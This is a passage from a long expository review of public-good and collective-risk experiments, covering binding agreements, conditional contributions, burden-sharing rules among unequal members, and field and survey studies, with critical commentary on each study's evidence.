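Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups without a binding agreement gave far too little when the range of possible targets was wide. Here, 15 of the 16 groups that voted on a whole list agreed to contribute 24, enough to meet any possible target. Most groups with equal costs needed only one or two ballots.

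With unequal costs, the cheapest way to contribute 24 would be for the two low-cost members to give the full 10 units each, but no group chose this. Of the 16 groups with unequal costs that voted, 14 chose contributions that gave all five members exactly equal payoffs, and the other two came very close. This cost them little, since at a total contribution of 24 the equal-payoff division left the group with 101 units of money, compared with 104.6 under the cheapest division.

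These groups agreed far more often than those in Munich, where 43 per cent of negotiations produced a list. One probable reason is that the groups in Karlsruhe could find a list that gave everyone the same payoff, whereas in Munich no efficient list did. Members in Karlsruhe also couldn't stay out, and everyone was certain to lose 10 if the vote failed. A unanimous vote therefore seems to work well when a fair division is easy to find and nobody can refuse to take part. The success rates are approximate, however, because there were only eight groups of each kind.

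### Offers that depend on other people's offers

A group can also bind its members without a common minimum by letting each person attach a condition to their contribution. Suppose four players with 20 units each play the linear game with *a* = 0.4, and each submits the offer "I will give 20 if the group gives at least 80." The four offers total 80, so all of them take effect and each player ends with 32. If one player withdraws their offer, the total can't reach 80, the other three offers lapse, and everyone ends with 20. Full contribution is therefore stable, but zero contribution is stable too.

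The condition has to be strict enough to prevent free riding. If three players offer to give 20 as long as the total is at least 60, the fourth can offer nothing and end with 44 while the other three get 24. Members therefore still have to settle what each should demand from the others. Reischmann and Oechssler have worked on mechanisms for conditional contributions, and *Coalitions Improve the Coordination and Provision of Public Goods* (Ball, Sarangi and Upadhyay, 2025) lists their 2018 work among the studies in which an extra stage before the contributions raises giving. The lowest-proposal rule is a simple version of conditional contribution, since a proposal of 75 amounts to "I will give up to 75 if everyone else here gives as much."

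Sharing the cost has a similar effect. In the experiment in *Voluntary Partnerships for Equally Sharing Contribution Costs* (Buso, Di Cagno and colleagues, 2025), players in groups of four could join a partnership whose members split the cost of their contributions equally. Each unit a partner contributes returns 0.4 to that partner. In a partnership of three, contributing it costs the partner a third of a unit, so even a selfish partner should give as much as possible. In a partnership of two, it costs half a unit, so a selfish partner should give as little as possible. As with the lowest-proposal rule, the number of members times *a* has to exceed 1 for a selfish member to gain by contributing.

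Groups of four players formed a partnership 76 per cent of the time, with two members in 32 per cent of cases, three in 28 per cent and all four in 16 per cent. Contributions could range from 5 to 20, and partners gave between 4.6 and 5.9 more than players did when no partnership formed. Partners in pairs also gave that much more, although it cost them money, while outsiders gave hardly anything extra. In about 11 per cent of the joining plans they submitted, players chose to join whatever happened, and in 10 per cent they chose never to join, so a rule based only on financial incentives will be wrong about quite a few people.

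### One reluctant member

The most obvious objection to the lowest-proposal rule is that one member can set a low minimum for everyone. If nine players in the Magdeburg game propose 50 and the tenth proposes 10, the rule requires only 10 from each. If nobody gives more, each player earns 900 instead of 2,500.

The tenth player is also 1,600 worse off, so a selfish player who understands the rule won't make such a proposal, but some people did. When the rule applied to all ten players, a few groups gradually reached the optimum, and others remained far below it because individual members kept making low proposals. Dannenberg and colleagues report that groups of four in an earlier experiment by the economist Henrik Orzen often reached full efficiency under the same rule. Part of the difference is due to probability. If each member has a one in ten chance of making a mistaken low proposal, a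 group of four contains at least one such member 34 per cent of the time and a group of ten 65 per cent of the time. Proposals rose on average from round to round, so repetition helps, but treaty conferences can't be repeated as often or as quickly as rounds in an experiment.

A member may also have good reasons for proposing nothing. In a group of four, someone with a return of 0.2 loses 0.2 each time the minimum rises by one unit, because they contribute 1 and get back only 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. If the other three each have a return of 0.4, they do better by negotiating without this member, since each of them gains 0.2 from every unit that all three commit to. But if one of the three also drops out, the remaining two can't gain from any agreement.

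Schmidt and Ockenfels accept this objection for climate policy. They write that some of the world's 192 countries will always be unwilling, and that an agreement including all of them on the lowest proposal would prevent any cooperation. They favour the economist William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate club, in which a few large economies first agree on a minimum and later use trade penalties and financial support to bring others in. Their experiment didn't test such a club. Players in the weakest-link game raised their contributions when others could shut them out, and trade penalties might work similarly because countries that stay outside would also lose something. But a club of a few large members first has to overcome the temptation to stay out, which kept 37 per cent of the equal parties in Munich from joining.

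Under majority voting, one reluctant member cannot block an agreement. Ball and colleagues tested this rule in a game where players could contribute either everything or nothing. Players chose whether to join a coalition, learned how many had joined, and then voted on whether all its members would contribute. The more public-spirited players tended to join, and contributions were higher than in a game without a coalition. However, the vote binds only those who joined, so this rule also leaves everyone else free not to contribute.

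Requiring unanimous agreement on a list doesn't solve the problem either. Each participant has the same power to block, and a blocked list leaves the group with no agreement at all, whereas a low proposal still leaves it with a minimum. Participants can also contribute more than the minimum. When the rule applied to all ten players in Magdeburg, about 60 per cent of contributions were above the required amount. Within the voluntary coalitions, where members knew that others had stayed out, only about a third were.

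## Groups whose members are unequal

When group members are identical, an equal split of the cost is fair because everyone pays the same amount, gives up the same share of their wealth and ends with the same payoff. If members differ in wealth, no division can achieve all three, so a group that agrees on how much to raise can still disagree about how much each member should pay.

### Three ways to divide one bill

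Suppose the work on the river now costs 60 units and is worth 30 to each of the four households. Two households have 60 units and the other two have 30.

| Division | Richer households pay | Poorer households pay | Richer households end with | Poorer households end with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 15 | 15 | 75 | 45 |
| Equal share of means (one third) | 20 | 10 | 70 | 50 |
| Equal final payoffs | 30 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

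All three divisions are stable and leave the group with 240 in total, so neither efficiency nor self-interest determines which one the group adopts. The richer households gain 15 units from the project under the equal-amounts division and nothing under the equal-payoffs division.

The numbers come from an experiment in *The Role of Fairness Ideals in Coordination Failure and Success* (Baranski, Reuben and Riedl, 2025). At New York University, 188 participants played a threshold game for 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, and lost their contributions if their group fell short of the threshold. Some groups had the endowments in the table. In others, all four members had 30 units, but the good was worth 60 to two of them and 30 to the other two. In the remaining groups, the members were identical.

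Before playing, each participant acted as a neutral arbitrator and chose the contributions for another group, knowing that the choice might determine what those people earned. In the identical groups, 93 per cent chose 15 each. In the unequal groups, about three-quarters chose one of the three divisions in the table or its equivalent for unequal benefits, but they didn't agree on which.

Self-interest explains only part of this disagreement. When endowments differed, poorer participants thought the two poorer members should together contribute 22 per cent of the total, while richer participants thought the poorer members should contribute 34 per cent. But people with the same endowment disagreed with one another almost as much as the whole group did. Only a little over half expected the other member with their endowment to choose the same division they had.

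| | Identical members | Unequal endowments | Unequal benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups reaching the target, round 1 | 73% | 31% | 38% |
| Groups reaching the target, rounds 11 to 20 | 81% | 58% | 62% |
| Success in the round after a success | 93% | 77% | 75% |
| Success in the round after a failure | 25% | 31% | 32% |

The unequal groups recovered from failure at least as often as the identical ones, but they had more trouble repeating a success. In the first round, most of their members contributed an amount that fitted one of the three divisions, but all four members followed the same division in only one of the 32 groups.

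Unequal groups that reached one of the three divisions kept to a fair division in the next round 91 per cent of the time. Those that reached exactly 60 units in some other way missed the target in the next round 24 per cent of the time. Both kinds of outcome are stable, so the money at stake doesn't explain the difference. Baranski and colleagues conclude that members keep to a division they recognise as fair, and that unequal groups struggle because they have several fair divisions to choose from. The second conclusion is safer, because the researchers chose which groups were unequal but not which found a fair division. Groups that found one may have had more accommodating members.

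Reuben and Riedl (2013) studied which contribution norms groups enforce when members can punish one another. They found that unequal groups enforce different norms of fairness, so the power to punish doesn't by itself determine which division is right.

### Inequality that comes from past payments

Members may find it easier to agree if they all know how the inequality arose. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) built such a history into the collective-risk game in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*. They had 240 students in Magdeburg play Milinski's version in groups of six. Each player started with €40, and the group had ten rounds to raise €120 or face a 50 per cent risk of loss.

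The computer made everyone's choices in the first three rounds. In the equal groups it took €2 per round from each player. In the unequal groups it took €4 per round from three players and nothing from the other three. The account then held €36 in both kinds of group, but in the unequal groups three players had €40 left and three had €28. In half of the groups of each kind, players made non-binding pledges after rounds 3 and 7.

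The groups then needed another €84. If all six players in an unequal group gave €2 in each of the seven remaining rounds, the rich would end with €26 and the poor with €14. A poor player could also expect €14 on average if nobody gave anything more, so splitting the remaining amount equally would give the poor certainty but no higher expected payoff. If the rich instead gave an average of €3 per round and the poor €1, the rich would end with €19 and the poor with €21.

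| | Groups reaching the target without pledges | Groups reaching the target with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With so few groups, the difference between five successes and two could easily be due to chance. The evidence that pledges helped is a little stronger, because success rose in both kinds of group. Players mostly kept their pledges, and the groups that kept them most closely were most likely to succeed.

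In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich and poor members each gave about €20 over the ten rounds, which removed the inequality. This was true even of the two that succeeded without pledges. In the unequal groups that failed, poor members gave an average of €18.17, including the €12 that the computer had taken, and rich members gave an average of €12.83. The groups began to diverge in round 4, the first in which players could choose how much to give. In that round, rich players gave €3.17 in the groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in those that failed.

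In a questionnaire after the game, 90 per cent of the poor players but only 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should give more in the remaining rounds. Among the rich, 75 per cent of those in successful groups agreed, compared with 53 per cent of those in failing groups. Tavoni and colleagues treat these views as a cause of success, but players answered after they knew the result, and some may have adjusted their opinion to fit what they had done.

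According to an earlier version of the paper, Tavoni, Dannenberg and Löschel (2010), *Coordinating to Protect the Global Climate*, the three automatic rounds were meant to make the rich feel responsible, since they were rich only because they had not paid. This history also made the problem easier than the one Baranski's groups faced. Everyone had started with €40, so if each player paid €20 over the whole game, they would all contribute the same amount and the same share of their means, and end with the same payoff. Players could disagree only about whether the first three rounds counted. Governments negotiating over the climate have no such common starting point. The 2010 paper lists four principles these governments have proposed for sharing the effort: equal emissions per person, equal percentage cuts, costs in proportion to emissions, and costs in proportion to national income.

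### When the poor carry more of the burden

In other experiments the poor gave a larger share of their money than the rich. Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, put 240 online participants into groups of four, two with £20 and two with £10. Each group had ten rounds to raise £30 and faced a 50 per cent risk of losing everything if it failed. Poor members gave 62 per cent of their money on average and rich members gave 48 per cent. Most groups succeeded, but the successful ones ended up more unequal than the failing ones.

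In the successful groups, the poor members gave 68 per cent and kept about £3.20. If nobody had given anything, they would have kept £5 on average, so they paid almost £2 each for certainty. The rich members got the same certainty without lowering their expected earnings, since they kept about £10.10 compared with an expected £10.

Before the game, participants said on average that a fair contribution would be £7.50 from each rich member and £4.04 from each poor one, which adds up to only £23 for the group. Malthouse and colleagues conclude that groups can fail even when everyone does what people consider fair. The evidence that the fair amounts add up to too little is good, but the £7.50 may partly reflect a test question participants had just answered. It asked how much each player would have to give on average for the group to succeed, and the correct answer was £7.50.

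It made no detectable difference whether members had earned their wealth in an arithmetic task or won it in a lottery. When they didn't know whether the task or the lottery had determined their wealth, rich members were more willing to help a group that had fallen behind.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports a similar pattern among 324 visitors to a fair in Barcelona, who played in groups of six with a 90 per cent risk of loss. In the unequal groups, members started with between €20 and €60. The poorest gave about 71 per cent of their money and the richest about 47 per cent. Every group reached its target of €120, perhaps partly because the researchers promised to spend the money raised on planting trees. The poorest players were also acting in their own interest. If the group failed, a player with €20 would keep only €2 on average,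 so it was worth paying up to €18 to prevent that.

### When the rich give in proportion or more

Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*, found no harm from inequality and no unfair burden on the poor. Their 510 students in Kiel and Rostock played a collective-risk game in groups of six with a target of €120. A group that missed the target had a two in three chance of losing much of its remaining money. In the equal groups, each member had €40 and stood to lose 75 per cent of what was left. In some groups, three members had €48 and three had €32. In others, three stood to lose 90 per cent and three 60 per cent. The last kind of group combined both inequalities, and the poorer members stood to lose the larger share.

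| | Groups reaching the target |
|---|---|
| Equal members | 38% |
| Unequal endowments | 57% |
| Unequal losses | 67% |
| Both | 59% |

Only the difference between the equal groups and those with unequal losses comes close to statistical significance, so the experiment shows that unequal endowments needn't hurt, but not that they help. Waichman and colleagues also report conflicting results from earlier experiments. In one collective-risk experiment, unequal endowments reduced the success rate from 87 to 62 per cent, and in another they were associated with a rise from 60 to 70 per cent.

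Successful groups with unequal endowments mostly shared the cost in proportion to means, with the richer half paying 61 per cent of the total and the poorer half 39 per cent. They had little choice, because only the proportional division left neither half worse off than if nobody gave. If everyone had paid €20, the poorer members would have kept €12, less than the €16 they could expect if nobody gave. If they had equalised final payoffs, the richer members would have kept €20, less than their expected €24. In Baranski's experiment, by contrast, all three divisions left everyone at least as well off as having no project, so members had more to disagree about.

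This can't be the whole explanation. By the same reasoning, groups with unequal losses should have divided the cost in proportion to those losses, but their members mostly paid equal amounts. Perhaps people take more notice of money that some members already have than of losses that may never happen.

The rules for contributing probably matter as well. In the Barcelona and Malthouse experiments, rich and poor players chose from the same cash amounts in each round. A player who kept to the middle of the range paid €20 in Barcelona or £7.50 in Malthouse's game. This was an equal share of the target, but it took all of the poorest player's money in Barcelona and three-quarters of a poor player's money in Malthouse's game. In Waichman's experiment, each member could give up to a tenth of their endowment per round, so a player who kept to the middle paid half of what they had. Giving middling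 amounts therefore puts a heavier burden on the poor under the first set of rules, but divides the cost in proportion to endowments under Waichman's.

This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied only the range of choices. Tavoni's players also chose from the same cash amounts, yet in their successful groups the rich gave more than the poor after round 3. The rich had watched the poor pay during the first three rounds, which may have outweighed the tendency to choose the middle option.

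The rich also give more when a group can hardly reach its target without them. In *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues gave the members of a group 34, 48, 62 and 76 tokens and asked them to put 132 tokens into one of several goods. Without the richest member, the other three would have had to contribute 92 per cent of their tokens. Groups settled on contributions that offset most of the difference in endowments.

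When members also preferred different goods, groups tended to fund the richest member's favorite, even if that member hadn't contributed the most early on. Corazzini and colleagues suggest that the richest member's preference served as a focal point. The poorer members therefore contributed less but had less influence over which good the group funded. Their loss was small in this experiment, since a funded good was worth 171 points to the member who preferred it and 159 to everyone else.

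### Rules that divide a chosen total

A group can adopt a burden-sharing rule and then decide only how much to raise, instead of letting the division develop round by round. Kesternich, Lange and Sturm tested this in groups whose members valued the good differently. The lowest-proposal rule determined each group's total, and a burden-sharing rule set each member's minimum share of it. Gallier, Kesternich and Sturm (2014) report in *Voting for Burden Sharing Rules in Public Goods Games* that the rule equalising payoffs did best for all the members. A later experiment with unequal endowments suggested that people's views of the rules depend on how members became rich or poor.

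Gallier and colleagues then let groups choose the rule themselves. In Magdeburg, 363 students played a linear game with *a* = 0.6 in groups of three, whose members had 20, 30 and 40 units. Some groups had up to three ballots to agree on one of three rules, and contributed without a rule if they failed. The table shows what each member would end with if the group contributed 60 units in total, and how the members voted.

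| | Equal amounts | Equal share of means | Equal final payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest member ends with | 36 | 42.7 | 46 |
| Middle member ends with | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Richest member ends with | 56 | 49.3 | 46 |
| Votes of the poorest members | 9% | 20% | 71% |
| Votes of the middle members | 12% | 42% | 46% |
| Votes of the richest members | 50% | 29% | 20% |

The rule also affects how much a group can agree to raise. Under equal amounts, the poorest member runs out of money when the total reaches 60 and the middle one when it reaches 80. The richest member would then pay for every further unit alone and lose 0.4 on each, so a selfish richest member won't propose a total above 80. Under the other two rules, all three members should be willing to contribute everything, which would leave each with 54.

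Most people voted for the rule that suited them, but equal payoffs still won most often because some of the richest members voted against their own interest or were outvoted. Of the 60 groups that voted, 28 chose equal payoffs, 13 chose to have members contribute equal shares of their means, 5 chose equal contributions, and 14 reached no agreement. Under majority voting, 97 per cent of groups agreed on a rule, compared with 58 per cent when the vote had to be unanimous. In 11 of the 14 groups that failed to agree, at least one member had voted the same way on every ballot.

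| | Average contribution, rule chosen by vote | Average contribution, rule imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal final payoffs | 26.3 | 21.5 |
| Equal share of means | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| Equal amounts | 20.3 | 21.2 |
| No rule | 8.1 | 17.5 |

The average member could give at most 30, so groups that voted for equal payoffs came close to the social optimum. Their richest members ended with 51.5 on average, nearly as much as the 52.7 in the few groups that voted for equal amounts. However, the richest members who had lost the vote gave only 33.1 of their 40 units, compared with 37.8 for those who had voted for equal payoffs.

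Part of the benefit of voting probably comes from selection, since a vote separates groups that can compromise from groups that can't. Gallier and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking only at groups that chose equal payoffs on the first ballot, and found that these still gave more than groups where the experimenters had imposed the rule. But this check doesn't rule out selection, because a group that immediately agrees to equalise payoffs is likely to have an unusually generous richest member.

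A rule can influence what people give even if it binds them only to a low minimum. Keser, Markstädter and Schmidt (2014), in *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision*, had 160 students in Göttingen play a linear game for 25 rounds with *a* = 0.5. One member of each group had 10 units, two had 15 and one had 20. Some groups had no minimum. The others had to contribute at least 24 units between them, which the experimenters divided in three ways:

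- a fixed minimum of 6 units each;
- a proportional minimum of 4, 6, 6 and 8 units, or 40 per cent of each member's endowment;
- a progressive minimum of 2, 6, 6 and 10 units, or 20, 40, 40 and 50 per cent.

The table gives averages for the first 20 rounds, with profits in the points that the experimenters paid out.

| | No minimum | Fixed | Proportional | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group contribution, out of 60 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 40.2 | 44.7 |
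| Profit of the member with 10 units | 43.3 | 42.3 | 45.6 | 52.2 |
| Profit of the members with 15 units | 49.3 | 49.0 | 50.3 | 52.0 |
| Profit of the member with 20 units | 50.8 | 57.1 | 54.3 | 53.2 |

A fixed minimum mainly benefited the richest member. The progressive minimum gave the poorest member the largest gain and was the only one that raised contributions significantly above those of groups with no minimum. Because it raised contributions so much, even the richest member earned slightly more than without a minimum, though less than under the fixed one.

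The progressive minimum did more than force the richest member to contribute more. Members with 15 units had the same minimum of 6 under all three schedules, but they were least likely to give only 6 under the progressive one. Keser and colleagues think that members use the schedule to judge what each of them should fairly contribute. Their data support this, since members of every kind tended to give a similar share of what they had left after meeting the minimum. Under the progressive schedule, the rich and middle members also responded less to what the others gave, which suggests that they accepted the poorest member's smaller contribution.

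Both experiments enforced the minimum automatically, and nobody could leave the group. The richest members in Göttingen would have earned more under a fixed minimum, and the richest members in Magdeburg cast half of their votes for equal amounts. A member who could stay out, like the parties in Schmidt and Ockenfels's negotiations, might refuse a progressive rule even though it does more for the group.

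## Field experiments, village studies and surveys

Most of the participants described so far were students who met strangers in a laboratory for an hour or two. Researchers have also run public good games in villages, on farms and in national surveys, and have run experiments on collections for real public goods, such as the bridge in *Funding a New Bridge in Rural Vietnam*. These studies test whether laboratory findings hold among people who differ widely in age, income and schooling, and who often have to keep sharing a road or a forest after the researchers leave. Researchers lose some control in these settings because participants bring habits and past disputes that nobody has recorded. When a villager gives money for a real bridge, the researcher also does not learn why.

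### High and low paths in Honduran villages

Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, ran a linear public good game with 2,591 people in 134 villages in western Honduras. Groups of five stayed together for ten rounds. Each round, every player had 12 lempiras, and the experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the group, so *a* was 0.4. Players earned between 98 and 290 lempiras per session, in a region where people typically earn about 50 a day in cash. Players couldn't talk, and they didn't know which of their neighbours were in their group or how many rounds there would be.

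The average contribution fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, or from almost 60 per cent of the endowment to about half. The fall in the German groups of eight was much steeper, from 42 to 13 per cent. But the two experiments differed in many ways besides who took part, including the size of the stakes and whether players knew which round was last, so the experiment can't show why the villagers kept giving.

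Meanwhile, after the third round, individual contributions visibly split into two clusters, one at 6 lempiras or less and the other above 6. Papamichalis and colleagues fitted a statistical model that assigns each player in each round to either a low state, with an average contribution of about 4 lempiras, or a high state, with an average of about 9. From one round to the next, players in the high state stayed there 97.4 per cent of the time, and players in the low state 99.1 per cent. Over the nine steps from the first round to the last, these rates imply that a player who started in the high state had a 79 per cent chance of never leaving it, compared with 92 per cent for a player who started in the low state.

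The raw contributions show more movement, though still more of it downwards than upwards.

| Contribution in round 1 | 6 lempiras or more in round 10 | Less than 6 in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 lempiras or more (1,527 players) | 1,055 (69%) | 472 (31%) |
| Less than 6 (1,064 players) | 195 (18%) | 869 (82%) |

These are the paths of individual players, although the paper's title refers to groups. Papamichalis and colleagues also report that villages where more than about 60 per cent of players started above 5.75 lempiras were likely to finish with high contributions. They interpret this as a critical mass beyond which cooperation sustains itself.

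The table suggests a simpler explanation. If a share x of a village's players start high, and players rise and drop at the rates in the table without influencing one another, then 0.69x + 0.18(1 − x) of them finish high. This is more than half when x is above about 62 per cent. So if a village finishes high when most of its players do, players' tendency to stay where they started would be enough to produce a threshold near 60 per cent. Each village's players were also split into three or four groups that never saw what the others gave, so high or low giving could not spread across the whole village during the game.

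Whether players followed their own group is also less clear than the researchers suggest. They estimate that a player gave about one lempira more for every extra lempira that the others had given on average in the previous round. To get this figure, they used the others' giving two rounds earlier to predict the others' giving in the previous round. This works only if the earlier round affects a player solely through the later one, and players may well remember both. A simpler regression showed no detectable effect of the others' previous contributions, though a model of whether players gave high or low amounts showed a clear one. The researchers' theory of the split also assumes that people dislike giving the same as the others, which is hard to reconcile with matching.

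First-round contributions were the best predictor of contributions late in the game. Men gave about 0.57 lempiras more per round than women, and more educated people gave slightly more. Age and food insecurity made no detectable difference. The researchers had mapped each village's friendships beforehand, and found that people gave about 0.3 lempiras more, out of 12, for every ten additional friends they had. They recommend getting well-connected villagers to contribute early, so that others follow. That might work where neighbours can see who gives, but the anonymous game didn't test it, and a difference of 0.3 lempiras is weak evidence for it.

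### A voted minimum among farmers and foresters

If early contributions tend to persist, a group could benefit from agreeing on a level before it starts. Nainggolan, Oude Lansink and colleagues (2026), in *Collective agreements and social norms in impure public goods provision*, tested a non-binding agreement with 141 farmers and foresters in Greece and Italy. An impure public good also benefits the giver directly.

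Participants played in groups of 8 to 12. In each round, every participant had 50 tons of plant material and could sell any part of it to the municipality for a guaranteed €100 per ton. The rest went to a biorefinery, a factory that makes products from such material. If the group delivered an average of at least 15 tons per member to the refinery, each ton delivered there had an even chance of earning its seller €350 or losing them €50, and it also produced €150 for the whole group to share equally. If the group delivered less, each ton delivered there cost its seller €100. Participants received a small fraction of these game amounts in cash.

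Once the group is sure to reach the target, a ton sold to the refinery earns its seller €150 on average, plus €15 from the shared return in a group of ten, while the municipality pays €100. A participant who doesn't mind risk should therefore sell all 50 tons to the refinery, and only those who dislike losses have a reason to hold back. The game tests whether people will take a risk together more than whether they resist free riding. Participants described themselves as more willing to take risks than European farmers usually do.

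Groups played five rounds without an agreement and five with one. In some groups, members voted on a minimum before each round, and the median vote, divided equally, became everyone's recommended contribution. In the others, the refinery suggested a minimum of 15 tons, just enough to reach the target. Anyone could give less, but participants who tried to saw a reminder.

| | Average delivery without a minimum | Average delivery with a minimum |
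|---|---|---|
| Minimum voted by the group | 29.8 tons | 33.2 tons |
| Minimum suggested by the refinery | 29.9 tons | 30.6 tons |

Deliveries were 3.4 tons, or about 11 per cent, higher with the vote, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Deliveries tended to rise with experience anyway, so the groups with a suggested minimum provide a fairer comparison. Compared with those groups, the gain was 2.7 tons, which could easily be due to chance. It rose to 3.5 tons when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the conditions of each session. The vote probably helped a little, but the evidence was weak even after this adjustment.

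It also isn't clear that voting itself made the difference. The voted minimum averaged 25.7 tons, far above the suggested 15, so the experiment changed both the level of the minimum and who chose it. In Kocher's Beijing experiment, a high minimum raised contributions and a low one hardly did, whoever chose it. Nainggolan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose giving other groups the minimum that voters chose. Unlike the lowest-proposal rule, a median vote doesn't let one reluctant member drag the minimum down, though members here could ignore the result.

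Before the first and sixth rounds, participants wrote down what they expected the others to give and what they thought was appropriate. At the start, they expected an average of 17.6 tons and thought 27.8 tons appropriate, while actual deliveries were nearly 30 tons. People who thought a larger amount appropriate gave more, but people's expectations didn't predict what they gave. This may be because the researchers didn't pay for accurate guesses and some participants left the question blank. Groups whose members voted for very different minimums also gave less, though this link weakened once the researchers accounted for other differences between participants and sessions.

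About a third of participants belonged to a farming or forestry cooperative, and the voted minimum had almost no effect on them. Nainggolan and colleagues suggest that bad experiences may have made members distrustful, but they didn't ask about any. They still conclude that cooperatives can organise such agreements effectively, though the result for members gives that conclusion little support.

### Surveys that change what people expect

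Bechtel and Scheve (2017), in *Who Cooperates?*, tested whether expecting others to cooperate makes people give more. They included a public good game in representative surveys of 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and led different respondents to expect different levels of cooperation from the others. Those who expected more cooperation gave significantly more. Because the researchers created the difference in expectations, the result can't be explained simply by generous people assuming that others are generous too.

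Almost half of the respondents were conditional cooperators, close to the 50 to 53 per cent in most of the laboratory studies of students described earlier. The findings on conditional cooperation therefore don't depend on using students, at least in these four rich countries. The conditional cooperators were richer, younger and more educated on average than other respondents. A survey shows only how individuals respond to what they expect others to contribute, not whether a group of conditional cooperators, watching one another over time, would settle on a high contribution level or slide to a low one.

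### Conditional cooperators and the state of a forest

In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010), Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld studied 49 existing groups of forest users in Ethiopia, each of which managed a forest in common. They used an experiment to measure how many members of each group were conditional cooperators and a survey to measure how much monitoring members did at their own cost. They then compared the results with measures of how well the forest was doing.

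Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully. Monitoring was one of the main ways conditional cooperators got others to cooperate. This makes sense because people who are willing to limit their tree cutting as long as others do need to know whether others are doing so. Players in laboratory experiments are told this after every round, but forest users have to spend time finding out.

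The comparison can't show whether conditional cooperation led to better forest management or resulted from it. *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management* addresses part of this problem by accounting for how groups formed and how they differed beforehand. In that study, groups had the best forest outcomes when they combined formal rules limiting use with cooperative values. Even a village with many willing members needs a rule that sets how much each may take, and a rule is less effective where few people are willing to follow it.

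How a group chooses its enforcers may matter too. Papamichalis and colleagues cite an experiment by Baldassarri and Grossman with Ugandan producer cooperatives, in which some groups elected a monitor who could punish members and others were assigned one at random. The groups with elected monitors contributed more. The researchers decided which groups held elections, so reverse causation can't explain this result, as it might in the forest comparison.

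### Do people who give in the game act on the climate?

The strongest evidence against relying on laboratory games comes from an experiment that observed the same people in such games and in a real contribution decision. Goeschl, Kettner and colleagues (2020), in *How much can we learn about voluntary climate action*, recruited 43 students and 92 other residents of the Heidelberg area. Each participant received €10 and could give any part of it towards retiring European emission permits, which cuts real emissions. Participants then played ten one-off public good games that differed in group size and the return on giving. They got no feedback between games, and the researchers paid them for one game picked at random.

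A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between giving in the game and giving for the climate, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. In the standard game, with three players and *a* = 0.4, the correlation was 0.14, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. At that value, contributions in the game would account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in climate giving. The table averages the correlations over similar games.

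| Games | Everyone | Students | Non-students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five games with average returns of 0.10 to 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Standard game, return of 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Four games with average returns of 0.42 to 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.13 | −0.03 |

The link was strongest among students in games that were more like the climate problem, where each person's contribution returns almost nothing to them and many people benefit. Four of the five games with low returns had 12 or 15 players. The highest correlation, 0.37, came from students playing in a large group with an average return of 0.10. It accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation and is based on about forty people, after the researchers removed one outlier.

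In two of the large, low-return games, the correlation between contributions and climate giving for the whole sample was lower than in the standard game. The three significant correlations for the whole sample all came from games in which a contribution returned a different amount to the giver than to the other members. Goeschl and colleagues suggest that games are more informative when they are designed to resemble the climate problem. The student results support this to some extent, but no game predicted climate giving among the other residents.

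Much of the link came from people who gave nothing. Of the 17 participants who contributed nothing in any game, 10 also gave nothing for the climate, compared with 43 of the other 118. When the researchers left out the students who gave nothing in both tasks, the highest student correlation dropped from 0.37 to 0.23. Games may therefore be more useful for identifying people who won't contribute at all than for predicting how much everyone else will give.

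Earlier studies gave mixed results. According to Goeschl and colleagues, Benz and Meier found that students' charitable giving in the laboratory correlated significantly with their giving in a university fundraiser. Laury and Taylor found a weaker link between students' play and their gifts to a local environmental good. Voors and colleagues found no significant link between subsistence farmers' contributions in a game and to a real community project, and Torres-Guevara and Schlüter found none among fishermen in Colombia. As in Heidelberg, the link seems to be stronger for students, though these studies also differ in what people were contributing to.

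Participants in the Heidelberg experiment decided whether to retire permits in a laboratory, using €10 the researchers had just given them, so the experiment doesn't show how games relate to driving less or insulating a house. More importantly, rules tested in games may still work elsewhere even if individuals' play correlates only weakly with their climate giving. One person may give generously in games but doubt that permits do any good, while another cares about the climate but sees a game with strangers as a chance to earn money. If both give more in both settings when the group has a refund or a binding minimum, the rule works in both, even though neither person's play predicts their climate giving. The Heidelberg results are a good reason not to use games to predict who will act, but to learn whether a rule works outside the laboratory, researchers have to change the rule there.

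### Fundraising with a target

Charities often raise money for a fixed target, much as in a threshold game. Many collect large gifts, called seed money, privately and announce them when the public campaign begins. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) cite a fundraisers' manual that recommends having 40 to 50 per cent of the goal pledged before going public. They found no measurements of whether this works, so they varied the amount of seed money in a real capital campaign, a drive to raise a fixed sum for a large purchase or project. Seed money affected contributions as theory predicts.

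In the dredger example, nobody paying is stable because no household can raise the 40 units alone. If a donor puts in 20 units first, any one household could pay the remaining 20 and end with 30 instead of 20, so nobody paying is no longer stable. Seed money can't work in exactly this way in a large campaign, because no ordinary donor could fill the gap alone. It may still make people more confident that the project will go ahead, or persuade them that it is worth supporting. Researchers can't tell from a campaign's receipts which of these effects occurred.

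A refund probably adds less when seed money has already made success likely. Economists in the United States have tried a scheme similar to the refund bonuses described earlier for environmental projects, in laboratory experiments and a field pilot. It compensates contributors if a collection to pay farmers for alternative practices falls short of its target. To qualify, a contributor has to pledge at least a set minimum. The minimum keeps people from pledging a token sum just to collect the payment, and it could also give donors a common level to aim for even if they never meet.

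## Agreements between states and experiments modelled on them

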